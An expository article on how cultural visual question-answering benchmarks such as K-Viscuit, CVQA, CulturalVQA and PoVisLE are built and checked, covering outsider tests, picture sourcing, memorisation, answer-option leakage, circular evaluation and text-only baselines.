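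Earlier benchmarks contain looser versions of this idea. The film-still questions about weddings cover the same event in different countries, and MaRVL applies the same task to different subjects, but neither benchmark matches its items one to one. CVQA has no comparison with an English-speaking culture, which Romero and colleagues list as a limitation.

Park and colleagues added knowledge instead of removing it. For K-Viscuit's food questions, they gave each model a document hand-picked for the picture. The score of LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model, rose from 44% to 79%, while that of GPT-4o, which already knew most of the answers, rose from 89% to 92%. The small model's large rise suggests that many of the questions need information it lacked. But a document about a dish also identifies the dish in the picture, so part of the rise may come from easier recognition.

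### The outsider test for K-Viscuit

Park and colleagues also tested people on part of their benchmark. They chose 25 pictures at random, sampling each subject in proportion to its size, and took one Type 1 and one Type 2 question for each picture. Twenty Korean graduate students in their mid-to-late twenties answered the 50 questions. The non-Korean group consisted of 14 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, who had 20 minutes and received $5.

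Random guessing scores 25% on average here. If someone knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, their expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The score corrected for guessing is therefore *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

| Group | People | Average score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans | 20 | 80.2% | 73.6% |
| Non-Koreans | 14 | 47.0% | 29.3% |

The correction widens the gap from 33 points to 44. This is good evidence that the questions, taken together, require knowledge more common among Koreans. But the two groups also differed in education and occupation. Asking both groups a few general questions would have shown how much that mattered.

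The Americans did well for people who were supposed to lack the cultural knowledge, partly because few of them were complete outsiders. Park and colleagues were looking for people with a limited understanding of Korean culture, but five of the 14 described themselves as very familiar with it, seven as somewhat familiar and two as slightly familiar. None chose "not familiar at all". People may exaggerate such ratings, but Korean food and television are popular in the United States, and an American who has eaten bibimbap can recognise it.

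The corrected figure may also overstate what the Americans knew, because the formula assumes that people who do not know the answer choose blindly among all four options. Someone who knows nothing about Korea but can rule out two options on every question will average 50%, slightly more than the Americans scored. The Americans could also have looked up answers, but they had little time to do so, with only 24 seconds per question. Park and colleagues mention no rule against it, whereas the instructions for *ChinaHeritaQA* forbade search engines.

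Park and colleagues do not report human scores separately for the two question types, which is the most serious gap in the results. If the Americans could only guess at the Type 1 questions, many of which have romanised Korean words as options, they would have averaged 25% on those and needed 69% on Type 2 to reach 47% overall. Outsiders would then often be able to answer the Type 2 questions, which are meant to test deeper cultural knowledge. The published average is equally compatible with the reverse, in which the Americans did better on Type 1.

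The Koreans' score also matters because, under the rule, insiders should find the questions easy. After correction, these Koreans did not know roughly a quarter of the answers, and they reported the most difficulty with history. Older Koreans might have done better on traditional tools and farming.

An outsider test can also identify individual questions that need rewriting. If 14 people guess at random on a four-option question, there is only about a 1% chance that eight or more will be right. A question that eight of the Americans answered correctly would therefore be worth reviewing, because it may be guessable or may concern something that Americans know as well as Koreans do.

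### Does naming a thing count as cultural knowledge?

More than a third of K-Viscuit's questions are Type 1, and naming is common in CulturalVQA as well. Awal and colleagues had GPT-4 sort CulturalVQA's questions by what they ask about. About 38% of the questions about food, 39% of those about drink and 47% of those about clothing ask only for a name or type. So how much these benchmarks test cultural knowledge depends partly on whether knowing a name counts as cultural knowledge.

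Knowing the name of what a picture shows arguably counts as cultural knowledge. In one of Park and colleagues' sample questions, the right answer is *sarangchae*, the men's quarters of a traditional Korean house, and the wrong options include the women's quarters and the family shrine. An outsider who sees an old wooden building would also need to know that Koreans distinguish these buildings and what sets them apart. Names are also a foundation for other knowledge. De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), in *Tanawpamana*, a benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, call recognition and basic facts "necessary, though not sufficient" for cultural understanding. They argue that a model cannot understand the significance of a site that it cannot identify.

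De Leon and colleagues also separate recognising a kind of thing, such as a castle, from recognising a particular one, such as Windsor Castle. In their easy naming questions, the wrong options belong to other kinds of site, so a person who sees a church can look for the option that sounds like a church. In the hard questions, all four options are of the same kind, so a person has to know the particular site. The models had more trouble with the hard questions.

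One argument against questions that ask for a name is that a model can name an object without knowing what it means. One CulturalVQA item asks what the object in the picture is a sign of in Nigerian culture. The accepted answer is royalty, but GPT-4 named the object instead, replying "Coral Beads". Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about art in *VULCA-BENCH*. They divide understanding into five layers, from visual perception to philosophical aesthetics, and note that a model may correctly identify plum blossoms in a Chinese ink painting without knowing that they stand for resilience. This example is weaker evidence against naming questions than it seems, because "plum blossom" is a botanical term used in many countries, unlike the Korean term *sarangchae*. Their upper layers also rely on art historians with at least ten years of specialisation, who know far more than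 most people in the culture.

Questions that ask for a name can also penalise people who understand the thing but don't know the word for it. Kołos and colleagues give the example of *wielka płyta*, the usual Polish term for prefabricated socialist-era housing. A foreign architect might describe the buildings accurately and explain how they were built without having heard the term.

A question that asks for the name of something in the picture tests perception if the answer is a word such as "stone" or "bridge". It also tests a little cultural knowledge if the name distinguishes one local thing from others that look similar to an outsider. Authors can keep questions of this second kind and report them separately, because names and customs are not equally hard for models. On CulturalVQA's clothing items, GPT-4 scored 60% on questions asking for a name and 40% on those about an associated custom,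 but most models in Park and colleagues' tests did worse on the naming questions.

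## How are pictures chosen, and when does the picture itself reveal the answer?

A well-worded question can still fail if the picture reveals the answer. A festival photograph may include a banner with the festival's name, or a model may have been trained on the same photograph with its caption. Both risks depend partly on where the pictures came from. CulturalVQA used pictures from web pages, CVQA used many that its annotators had taken themselves, and PoVisLE used both kinds.

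### From a web page to a question

Awal and colleagues began with CANDLE, a data set of 1.1 million statements about cultures in about 196 countries. Each statement is linked to the page it came from in C4, a large collection of English web pages. A statement about lavash therefore leads to a page about lavash, which probably has a picture of the bread. They turned these links into questions in four steps:

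1. They collected the pictures from the linked pages.
2. They removed pictures smaller than 100 pixels, pictures more than twice as long as they were wide or the reverse (often banner advertisements), and pictures with keywords such as "logo".
3. They scored how well each remaining picture matched its statement, using CLIP, and discarded those that scored below 23.
4. They showed the rest to annotators, favouring high scores. The annotators wrote questions about suitable pictures and skipped the others.

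OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pictures and captions from the web. The model turns a picture and a text into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the text fits the picture. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a threshold of 23 presumably means a cosine of 0.23.

Awal and colleagues chose this threshold after checking pictures for 200 statements by hand. Of the pictures that passed the filter, 92% were relevant (precision), and 96% of the relevant pictures passed (recall).

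Annotators skipped 19.64% of the pictures, far more than the 8% expected from the precision alone, probably because CLIP does not measure whether an annotator knows the subject of a picture.

Awal and colleagues see little risk that CLIP introduced a Western bias, because the pictures already came from pages about particular cultures. But the CLIP filter could favour the best-known things within each culture, since CLIP learned from web captions. The recall of 0.96 covers all the checked statements together and could be lower for a country with few pages in English. The filter may also have helped LLaVA-1.5, one of the models they tested, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP to process pictures and the filter removed pictures that CLIP could not match with text.

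Awal and colleagues are more concerned about the source, because English-language pages mostly cover popular concepts from well-represented cultures. Letting annotators skip poor pictures did not fully make up for this. The team suggests that pages in other languages would yield rarer concepts.

### Photographs from the annotators

For CVQA, Romero and colleagues preferred annotators' own photographs, mainly to avoid pictures that were already online. Annotators could also ask family and friends to donate some. If they had nothing suitable, they could use openly licensed pictures from sites such as Wikimedia Commons and Flickr, but had to record the web address. Food is easier for most people to photograph than famous people are, so CVQA has the most personal photographs in its food category and the fewest in public figures and pop culture.

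Other teams have since asked for personal photographs. Tonja and colleagues encouraged them for their African benchmark. Kołos and colleagues compared nine cultural benchmarks with pictures and listed four that include annotators' own photographs: PoVisLE, Afri-MCQA, TaiwanVQA and JEEM, which covers Arabic dialects.

People may have already posted their personal photographs online. *FoodieQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on regional Chinese food, collected pictures through a survey distributed on two Chinese social media platforms. Contributors had to confirm that they had neither downloaded their picture from the web nor uploaded it there. Of the 502 pictures received, 389 passed the quality checks. The PoVisLE guidelines are less strict. They require contributors to declare that they own a picture and agree to share it, which someone could truthfully do for a photograph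 they had already posted online.

PoVisLE's annotators first chose pictures themselves, taking 39.5% from their private collections. Kołos and colleagues worried that annotators would favour subjects from their own lives and regions, so in the second stage the team assigned pictures from Poland-related categories on Wikimedia Commons. Annotators could reject a picture as low-quality or unsuitable, or mark it as outside their expertise so that someone else could write the question.

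Many pictures had several questions, so a model that failed to recognise one building could lose several points for the same mistake. To spread the questions over more pictures, Kołos and colleagues used CLIP again, this time to rank possible replacements from the same Wikimedia categories by their similarity to the original picture. An annotator then checked whether any of them could replace the original for a particular question. A slightly different crop of the same photograph did not count, but part of a painting could replace the whole if it showed enough to answer the question.

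The replacements raised the number of pictures from 790 to 1,117 without adding questions, so the average fell from 3.0 questions per picture to 2.1. The replacement pictures did not have to change the answer, unlike the second pictures in VQA v2. They came from Wikimedia, which reduced the share of private pictures to 28.74% (321 of 1,117).

### Text and other clues in the picture

Romero and colleagues told annotators to blur or crop out any text that contained the answer. How much a piece of text reveals depends on the question. Suppose a question asks in which month "this celebration" takes place, and the photograph shows the Mama Negra festival with a banner. If the banner shows the date, anyone who can read it can answer. If it shows only the festival's name, a person still has to know the month but no longer has to recognise the festival from its costumes, which the writer tried to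 require by leaving the name out of the question.

Text in a picture can give away the answer to one question but not to another. In Kołos and colleagues' banknote example, one question is about the king's dynasty and another is about his name, Zygmunt I Stary (Sigismund the Old). If the name is legible in the photograph, anyone can copy it, but naming the dynasty still requires knowing some Polish history.

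Some questions are meant to test reading. *VisTW* (2025), a benchmark for Traditional Chinese in Taiwan, includes everyday scenes with street signs and menus. PoVisLE covers spelling and dialect, and some of its pictures contain Polish text. Blurring a menu would rule out questions about what a local customer would understand by a dish listed on it. A reasonable rule is to keep text that the question is about and hide text that states the answer or names what the viewer is supposed to recognise.

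In a multiple-choice item, a model may be able to use text in the picture without understanding it. In the Korean version of CVQA's question about the stone bowl, the right answer is 돌솥. If those characters appeared on a restaurant sign in the picture, a model could match their shapes to the option. In the English version, the option is "Dolsot", so the model would also have to transliterate them.

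Hiding text can leave clues of its own. A blurred patch on the side of a bus suggests that the question is about the company that runs it. CVQA's annotators also had to hide the faces of private individuals but could show those of public figures, so a visible face suggests that the person is well known. Cropping avoids these traces but may cut out parts of the scene that a viewer needs.

A photograph's file can also contain metadata, such as where it was taken. Romero and colleagues removed all metadata from CVQA's pictures. Most vision-language models receive only the picture, so this probably protects contributors' privacy more than it improves the test. File names and web addresses may be a bigger risk. On Wikimedia Commons they often describe the subject, so a researcher who includes one in the prompt may tell the model what the picture shows.

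### Pictures that a model may remember

Developers train vision-language models on large numbers of web pictures and captions. If these included a captioned photograph of puto bumbong, a rice cake, the model may recall the caption when a benchmark uses the same photograph, even if it would not recognise the dish in a new one. Its score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles the photographs people show it. But a model that has learned what puto bumbong looks like from many other pictures has the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test.

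CulturalVQA's pictures are especially vulnerable to this problem because each comes from a web page that also contains a statement about the culture. A model may have learned the picture and the relevant fact from the same page. Other researchers had already used C4 to build Multimodal C4, a huge public corpus that combines C4's text with pictures from the original web pages.

If memory has a large effect, models should do better on web pictures than on private ones. Romero and colleagues compared the two kinds for six models, and Li and colleagues for three. The CVQA figures are for the English questions.

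| Benchmark | Model | Annotators' or contributors' pictures | Web pictures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% | 49.7% | +0.9 |
| CVQA | InstructBLIP | 48.3% | 49.1% | +0.8 |
| CVQA | CLIP | 41.2% | 43.1% | +1.9 |
| CVQA | mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 40.1% | 38.7% | −1.4 |
| CVQA | M-CLIP | 38.1% | 37.4% | −0.7 |
| CVQA | mBLIP-mT0 | 31.2% | 31.9% | +0.7 |
| FoodieQA | Yi-VL-6B | 47.6% | 50.9% | +3.3 |
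| FoodieQA | Idefics2-8B | 45.6% | 47.1% | +1.5 |
| FoodieQA | Qwen-VL-12B | 43.8% | 48.0% | +4.2 |

Romero and colleagues suggest that the web pictures may be closer to the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP, but they acknowledge that the other models show no consistent trend. The differences are also small. Even if CVQA's 10,374 questions were split evenly between the two sources, the margin of error on each difference would be about 1.9 points, as large as the largest difference.

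The web pictures and personal photographs also differ in subject. CLIP scored 46.1% on public figures and pop culture, where personal photographs are rarest, and 39.2% on food, where they are most common, so its advantage on web pictures could come entirely from the difference in subjects. On the local-language questions, LLaVA-1.5 had a wider gap, with 34.2% on personal photographs and 37.4% on web pictures. The share of personal photographs varied between countries, however, so the mix of languages may explain some of that gap. Comparing the two sources within each country and category would be more informative.

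Li and colleagues avoided the problem with subjects by changing only the pictures. They searched the web for the names of the dishes and found replacement pictures for 171 of the 256 single-picture questions. All three models did better with the web pictures, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the models may have trained on those pictures.

This is better evidence than CVQA's, but it has another explanation. Contributors had photographed what they ate at home, in canteens and from delivery boxes, while a web search for a dish tends to return clear, typical pictures, which are easier to recognise even for a model that has never seen them. The numbers are also small, since Qwen-VL's rise of 4.2 points amounts to at most 11 questions. Web pictures posted after the model's training ended could separate the two explanations, because they would be just as typical but the model could not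 have memorised them.

PoVisLE could provide a newer comparison because Kołos and colleagues record the source of every picture, but they have not published separate scores for the private pictures.

Museum pictures can also be used to test for memorisation, since both the photographs and the catalogue entries are public. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) showed nine models pictures of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and asked for each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. As a control, two of the models were given only the museum's name and the object's title, without the picture. These two models scored 12.6 to 32.2 points higher on culture, period and origin when they had the pictures. They were therefore using the pictures, but they could have been either judging an object's style or remembering its catalogue photograph.

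The other results suggest that the nine models had not memorised much of the catalogues. They got all five details right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. GPT-5.4-mini did so for 7.9%, compared with the 2.1% expected if its successes on the five details had been independent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models know a few objects as a whole. But part of the gap must have a simpler cause, because the details are correlated. Anyone who recognises a vase as ancient Greek, for example, also knows its culture and probably its origin.

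### After the pictures are released

Publishing a benchmark makes its private photographs public. Romero and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Tonja and colleagues all released theirs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Anyone who gathers training data there can copy each picture with its question and correct answer, which reveal more than an ordinary caption would. Li and colleagues chose a licence that forbids distributing modified versions, following advice from Jacovi and colleagues in 2023 on protecting test data. Such a licence may deter careful companies, but it cannot stop automated copying.

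Publishing a benchmark also limits what later researchers can learn from its personal photographs. Romero and colleagues could compare personal photographs with web images because the personal photographs were new in 2024. For models trained since then, both groups of pictures were already on the web.

Authors can protect a benchmark for longer by keeping part of it as a held-out test set. They can withhold whole items and run models on them themselves, which keeps the pictures private. They can also release the pictures and questions, withhold only the answers, and score what others send in, but a developer can then still hire people to answer the questions and train on the results.

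Kołos and colleagues describe 406 of PoVisLE's questions as a public validation set and the other 1,960 as a held-out test set. They also say they are releasing the dataset, without distinguishing between the two sets, so it is unclear how much access outsiders have to the test questions. Either way, testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 through an online service meant sending the pictures and questions to other companies. The reference answers could stay on the researchers' own computers.

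Outsiders cannot check held-out questions for legible banners or wrong answers, but holding questions out can help to reveal memorisation. A model that has trained on the public questions should do better on them than on held-out questions of the same difficulty. PoVisLE is not ideal for this comparison, since Kołos and colleagues chose the public questions to illustrate the range of types and kept most of the open-ended ones for the test set. In their results, Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning scored 77% on the public questions and 71% on the test questions, while Gemma-4-31B without reasoning scored 55% and 59%. These gaps probably reflect differences between the two sets of questions, so future researchers would have to compare a new model's gap with gaps like these.

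## How do answer options give the answer away?

A multiple-choice item lists the right answer among its options, so a model can sometimes pick it out without the knowledge the item is meant to test. It may rule out distractors that are implausible or come from the wrong country, or choose the only option that fits the picture.

### Options that a guesser can rule out

The examples that Romero and colleagues give to CVQA's question writers include a photograph of some statues in Ireland. A question in Irish asks which city the statues are in, and the options are Dublin, Paris, Cork and Berlin. A guesser can reason as follows:

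1. The question is in Irish, so the picture probably comes from Ireland.
2. Paris and Berlin are not in Ireland, which leaves Dublin and Cork.
3. Dublin is the capital and much the larger city, so it probably has more statues that people photograph.

The second step raises the chance of being right from 25% to 50%, and the third raises it further. The guesser finds the right answer, Dublin, without looking at the picture. If the writer had used Limerick and Galway instead of Paris and Berlin, knowing that the picture came from Ireland would not have helped.

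Two more questions go with the same picture. The first asks which river is beside the statues, and a guesser who recognizes the country can rule out only the Thames, since the other options (the Liffey, the Shannon and the King's River) are all Irish. The second asks which historical event the statues depict, and the options are the Great Famine, the 1916 Rising, the Flight of the Earls and "the 1835 war". Knowing the country doesn't help here, but the picture does. Dublin's famine statues beside the Liffey are gaunt figures in ragged clothes, and only one option relates to hunger, so someone who had never heard of the Great Famine could still choose it.

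Park and colleagues found similar problems in CVQA's Korean questions. One item lists Seattle alongside Gwangju, Seoul and Busan. In 14 of the 290 items, the right answer is "Korea", so Romero and colleagues' prompts that name the country would give it away.

Options can also differ in form. CVQA's question about what cooks call a stone bowl has the options "Dolsot", "Bokjumeoni", "Pot" and "Pan". Pots and pans are not bowls, and a *bokjumeoni* is a lucky pouch, so a Korean could answer without seeing the picture. When Park and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo to draft items for K-Viscuit, they told it never to mix romanised Korean words with English translations in the same set of options. But one sample item in that prompt has the answer "Gosiwon" (a building of tiny rented rooms) and the distractors "Officetel", "Apartment" and "Share house". A guesser who knows the benchmark is about Korea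 can pick the one word that looks fully Korean.

A simple program can sometimes use such clues. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested six video question-answering benchmarks. A set of fixed rules that used no model, only the wording of the questions and options, scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance.

### Choosing closer distractors

Under CVQA's guidelines, writers should choose distractors that are "relevant, not obvious wrong answers". As the Irish example shows, this leaves much to the writer's judgment. Other teams have used more specific rules.

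*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) describes an automatic method that takes the wrong options from other regions' answers to the same question. This guarantees options of the right type, such as four foods or four sports. But if the options for a picture of puto bumbong were rice cakes from the Philippines, Korea, Japan and China, a model would only need to know which one was Filipino.

The prompt in *CultureVLM* (2025) avoids giving the answer away by keeping the options within one culture. Its example lists Peking duck alongside Cantonese roast duck, Sichuan spicy duck and Nanjing salted duck, so recognising the dish as Chinese does not help. The prompt also warns against options so similar that they become ambiguous. The duck example runs that risk, because a photograph of a whole roast duck may not show which style the cook used.

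*DRISHTIKON* (2025), a benchmark on Indian culture, usually combines three kinds of distractor in an item: one close in meaning to the answer, one that reflects a popular misbelief, and one that is unrelated but superficially similar. The misbelief is useful because it attracts people who know a little about the subject. The unrelated option is easier to rule out, and doing so raises a guesser's chance from one in four to one in three.

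In PoVisLE, Kołos and colleagues vary the distractors with the difficulty of the question. Easier questions may have distractors that closely resemble the answer, while harder questions may have less subtle ones, provided they remain plausible. This evens out the difficulty, but it also makes wrong options easiest to eliminate on the questions that require the most knowledge.

These rules mostly concern how the options relate to one another and to the question. Park and colleagues also consider the picture in their prompt for naming questions, where they recommend distractors that resemble the right answer in colour, shape or texture and belong to the same culture.

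### Answering without the question

While writing PoVisLE, Kołos and colleagues regularly ran the question-free test on the multiple-choice items with 11 models to see how often the picture and options were enough to find the right answer. If the models succeeded on an item more than roughly 60% of the time, the annotators reviewed it. They could replace the distractors with more plausible ones, add options, include "none of the above", or turn the item into an open-ended question.

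The final benchmark still had a large leak. The table shows the results on the 643 multiple-choice items in the test set.

| Model setting | With the question | Without the question | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 65.94% | 55.99% | 9.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning | 64.07% | 51.79% | 12.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.52% | 47.74% | 14.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.28% | 53.03% | 8.25 |
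| Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | 56.45% | 39.50% | 16.95 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 45.26% | 39.97% | 5.29 |

Without the question, the models kept 70% to 88% of their normal scores. Their scores fell much further when they had the question but no picture.

Kołos and colleagues conclude that models cannot solve PoVisLE from clues in the answer options alone. This is true of the benchmark as a whole, but removing the question lowered multiple-choice scores much less than the overall score. The overall score averages three formats, and it fell by about half because models without the question scored 0% on open-ended items and 45% to 53% on yes/no items, where guessing gives 50%.

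The 60% rule helps explain why so much leakage remained. An item that six of the 11 models solved without the question has a success rate of 55%, so it would not have needed a review. The strongest models could therefore solve many items that passed the check. A stricter rule would flag any item that the best two or three models solved consistently, but it would also flag some good items.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still need cultural knowledge. Suppose it sees a photograph of a Polish castle and the names of four Polish castles. It can infer that the question asks for the castle's name, but it still has to know which castle this is. The question-free score therefore includes both items that need no cultural knowledge and items that need it but whose question adds little. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the high scores may arise because the right answer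 is the one most compatible with the picture, or because some distractors are less plausible than others.

In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) examined the first of these causes in six general benchmarks, three with pictures and three with videos. Small open models averaged 61.1% with the question and 51.6% without it. Zhang and colleagues then used CLIP to choose the option that best fitted the picture, without the question, and it scored 42.1%. The right option must therefore often have described the picture visibly better than the distractors did.

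### Why naming questions are the most exposed

Matching works best when the options name things that a picture can show. If one option is "Puto bumbong" and the picture shows puto bumbong, they match whatever the question is. But if the question asks which month a festival is in, the answer may be "September", which describes nothing in the picture. To choose it, a model has to recognise the festival, infer that the question is about its date, and recall the month.

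Distractors that look like the answer make it harder to choose correctly by crudely matching the picture to the options. In CVQA's question about the name of the purple rice cake, the distractors are suman, kutsinta and sapin-sapin, which are also Filipino rice cakes. An outsider who can see that the picture shows a rice cake still has to guess which one. But a model that knows all four cakes can pick the right one without the question, so better distractors will not lower its question-free score to chance. For naming questions, a strong model's high score may reflect knowledge. To see whether an item is too easy, authors need to test it on outsiders, or at least on a weaker matcher such as CLIP.

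The question is necessary only if all the options fit the picture. Suppose the photograph of puto bumbong also shows grated coconut, brown sugar and a banana leaf, and these four things are the options. A model cannot know which one to choose without the question. But if the question asks about the brown substance, someone from outside the culture can probably pick the sugar. Choosing distractors from the picture can therefore reduce the need for cultural knowledge, even though it makes the question matter more.

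Questions about facts that the picture does not show can avoid this trade-off. The distractors can be right answers to other questions about the same thing. In Kołos and colleagues' example, a banknote shows Sigismund the Old. A question could ask who the king's father was. The answer is Casimir IV, and the distractors could be two of Sigismund's brothers, John Albert and Alexander, and his son, Sigismund Augustus. All four men are connected to Sigismund, so matching the options to the picture does not favour the father. A person has to read the question to know which relative to choose, and has to know Polish history to identify him.

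A question writer can also include a distractor that fits the picture better than the answer does. For the question about which sport a man's wife is known for, the man's own sport is a good distractor. A model that skips the question or ignores the word "wife" will tend to choose it.

Zhang and colleagues automated the writing of wrong answers that fit the picture. One model described the picture or video, and a second used the description to write 128 wrong answers. A program then sorted these into four groups by meaning and took the answer from each group that best fit the picture. They tested the method on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos with five options each. With these wrong answers, the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, fell from 62% to 26% when it wasn't shown the question, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When it was shown the question, its score fell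 from 80% to 50%.

The fall in the normal score may partly reflect bad items. Zhang and colleagues did not have people systematically check the new distractors, so some of the "wrong" answers could be right. The risk would be greater in a cultural benchmark, where a language model might offer a regional name for the correct dish as a distractor. The method could also create the opposite leak, because the new distractors may fit the videos better than the answers do. That might explain why DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored only 18% without the question, slightly below chance. A model could exploit this leak by avoiding the best match.

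### Asking again in a different order

Circular evaluation deals with a separate problem, which is that a model may favour a position in the list. With the Irish options, a researcher would ask the question four times:

- Dublin, Paris, Cork, Berlin
- Paris, Cork, Berlin, Dublin
- Cork, Berlin, Dublin, Paris
- Berlin, Dublin, Paris, Cork

The model has to choose Dublin every time, so a model that always picks the first option fails the item. With *k* options, a random guesser's chance of passing falls from 1/*k* to (1/*k*)^*k*. For four options, that is a drop from 25% to about 0.4%. PoVisLE's items have two to eight options, and a random guesser's expected score on the test set is 0.38%.

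Rotating the options does not stop a model from matching the picture to an option or preferring Dublin because it is the capital, since neither strategy depends on the order. The 0.38% baseline assumes a new random guess for each order, but a model with a fixed preference repeats its choice. If it prefers one of four options for a reason unrelated to the answer, it still passes 25% of the time. PoVisLE's items have 4.3 options on average, so its question-free scores are best compared with a baseline of about 25%. Against that baseline, the leak is still large, but much smaller than a comparison with 0.38% would suggest.

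The method also penalises models that are usually right but inconsistent. If a model chooses the right option 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass all four rotations only 81% of the time.

On K-Viscuit, circular evaluation lowered the score of every model that Park and colleagues selected, by 16.9% to 30.4% of its original value. Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell the most. It had scored 61% with the options in a single order, so its circular score would be about 42%. Park and colleagues suggest that models may favour certain positions. Some of the drop probably also comes from uncertain answers that changed between orders.

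Newer models may be less sensitive to order. Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and separately replaced the option letters with numbers. Neither change moved its score on any of their six benchmarks by more than 1.3 points. But comparing average scores is a weaker test than circular evaluation. If a model loses some items and gains as many others when the order changes, its average stays the same, whereas circular evaluation would count all those items as failures.

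The hard version of *CulturalBench* (2024), a text-only benchmark, splits each four-option item into four separate true/false questions and requires the right answer to all of them. A random guesser passes about 6% of the time ((1/2)⁴), which is more often than under circular evaluation, though elimination is less useful. A model that knows only that the statues are in Ireland could reject Paris and Berlin, but it would then have to judge Dublin and Cork separately, and it would fail the item if it called both true. The format would not prevent picture matching, since a model could still accept only the option that fits the picture.

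### Taking the options away

Removing the options prevents both elimination and matching. Romero and colleagues prepared for this by telling CVQA's writers that every question must make sense without its options. They reject "What song is not performed by this musician", for example, because it has countless right answers without a list to choose from.

Removing the options from the prompt lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 49.6% to 30%. The model's answer was taken to be whichever of the four option phrases it was most likely to produce, which avoided the need to judge free-text answers but means that random guessing still scores 25%. After the correction for guessing used earlier for the K-Viscuit participants, the score falls from 33% to 7%, so the model had almost no success without seeing the options. Part of this fall may be due to the scoring method, since a model can give a rare local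 name a low probability even when it recognises the thing.

LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 45.07% on K-Viscuit's food questions when it was given answer options. Park and colleagues then sampled 80 of these questions, removed the options, and had two native Koreans assess the model's free-text answers. The model got 29 questions right (36.25%) and 34 wrong, and gave no direct answer to the other 17.

This smaller fall is weak evidence of leakage. With only 80 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points in either direction, which is larger than the fall. Guessing could also explain the whole fall, because 45.07% with four options is only 27% after correcting for guessing. The model scored higher than 27% without the options, possibly because the assessors accepted any accurate answer, even one that differed from the reference.

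A larger gap would not prove leakage either. Without options, a model has to recall a name instead of recognising it, which is harder for people too. A Korean may forget the word *sarangchae* but choose it immediately from a list, and that choice still takes knowledge of Korean houses. Options also show how specific the answer should be. Someone who sees puto bumbong and writes "rice cake" is correct but too general, and a list of four kinds of rice cake would have shown that a more specific name was needed.

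Tonja and colleagues report a much larger gap on their African benchmark. On the English questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% with options and 38% without, while smaller models scored 50% to 59% with options and 9% to 24% without. If the items have four options, guessing accounts for only about seven points of Gemini's 40-point gap. The rest could come from elimination, matching, recognition or strict scoring of the free-text answers.

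PoVisLE's scores cannot show whether answer options give the answer away, because its multiple-choice and open-ended items are different questions. Two of the 16 model settings scored higher on the open-ended items. Qwen3.5-397B without reasoning, for example, scored 52% on the open-ended items and 45% on the multiple-choice items. A multiple-choice item counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options.

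Piercy and colleagues separated some of these causes. They had a language model that couldn't see the video match each free-text answer to the closest option. On the EgoSchema benchmark, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 81% with options and only 23% or 30% without them, depending on which model judged the answers. Matching the same answers to the options raised the score to 74%, so most of the gap came from how the judges scored the answers. On LVBench, another benchmark, Gemini scored 84% with options and 56% or 64% without them, and matching raised the score only to 68%.

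They also tested systems that search a video in several steps, and showed each system the options only after it had finished searching. In all 18 comparisons, the score was within 3.4 points of the score with options from the start. The options therefore helped mainly with choosing an answer, not with finding evidence.

Designers of cultural benchmarks could show a model a picture, ask for a free-text answer, then show it the options and record both responses. They could do the same with people who do not know the culture, to find the items those people answer correctly only after seeing the options. Those items most need new distractors.

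## How do authors test whether the picture was needed?

In a text-only test, a model answers the questions without the pictures. If it scores almost as well as it did with them, it barely needed them. Researchers differ in what they leave in the prompt. A low score can mean that the questions require the picture, but it can also mean that the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer.

### What stays in the prompt

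Awal and colleagues ran three versions of the test on CulturalVQA, each with GPT-4. Park and colleagues ran a fourth version on K-Viscuit.

| Version | What the model receives | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone (CulturalVQA) | The question | The wording and general knowledge are enough |
| Question and country (CulturalVQA) | The question and the name of the country | The picture mainly shows where the scene is |
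| Question and object names (CulturalVQA) | The question and the names that Google Lens, an image-search tool, finds for the picture | A rough idea of what the picture shows is enough |
| Noise picture (K-Viscuit) | The question, the four options and random pixels | The wording or the options give the answer away |

On CulturalVQA, giving GPT-4 the object names raised its score more than giving it the country did, but the score stayed far below the 61% it averaged with the pictures. Awal and colleagues conclude that answering the questions requires visual understanding. That is true of the set as a whole, but an average over 2,378 questions can hide items that need no picture, such as the one about what women are obligated to wear.

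The object names come from the picture, so the version that includes them is not strictly a text-only test. If Google Lens returns "puto bumbong" for the photograph of the purple rice cake, GPT-4 only has to recall the season. The remaining gap could come from details that a list of names leaves out, or from pictures that Google Lens misidentified.

The object names worked exceptionally well for Brazil, where GPT-4 also got its best score with the pictures, 76%. Awal and colleagues suggest that the Brazilian questions often need only a coarse look at the picture. It may also have helped that the pictures came from public web pages, since an image search could have found the same photograph with its caption. Names would probably be less useful for private photographs.

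For K-Viscuit, Park and colleagues replaced each picture with one of the same size made of random pixels drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Accuracy dropped substantially for every model they tested this way, on both the naming questions and the questions about cultural knowledge. Llama-3.2-11B fell the most and Molmo-7B-D the least, which they attribute to differences in how much the models depend on the picture. Part of the difference may instead come from Llama's higher starting score, which was 68% with the pictures, compared with 61% for Molmo. If both had dropped to the 25% expected from guessing, Llama would have lost 43 points and Molmo 36.

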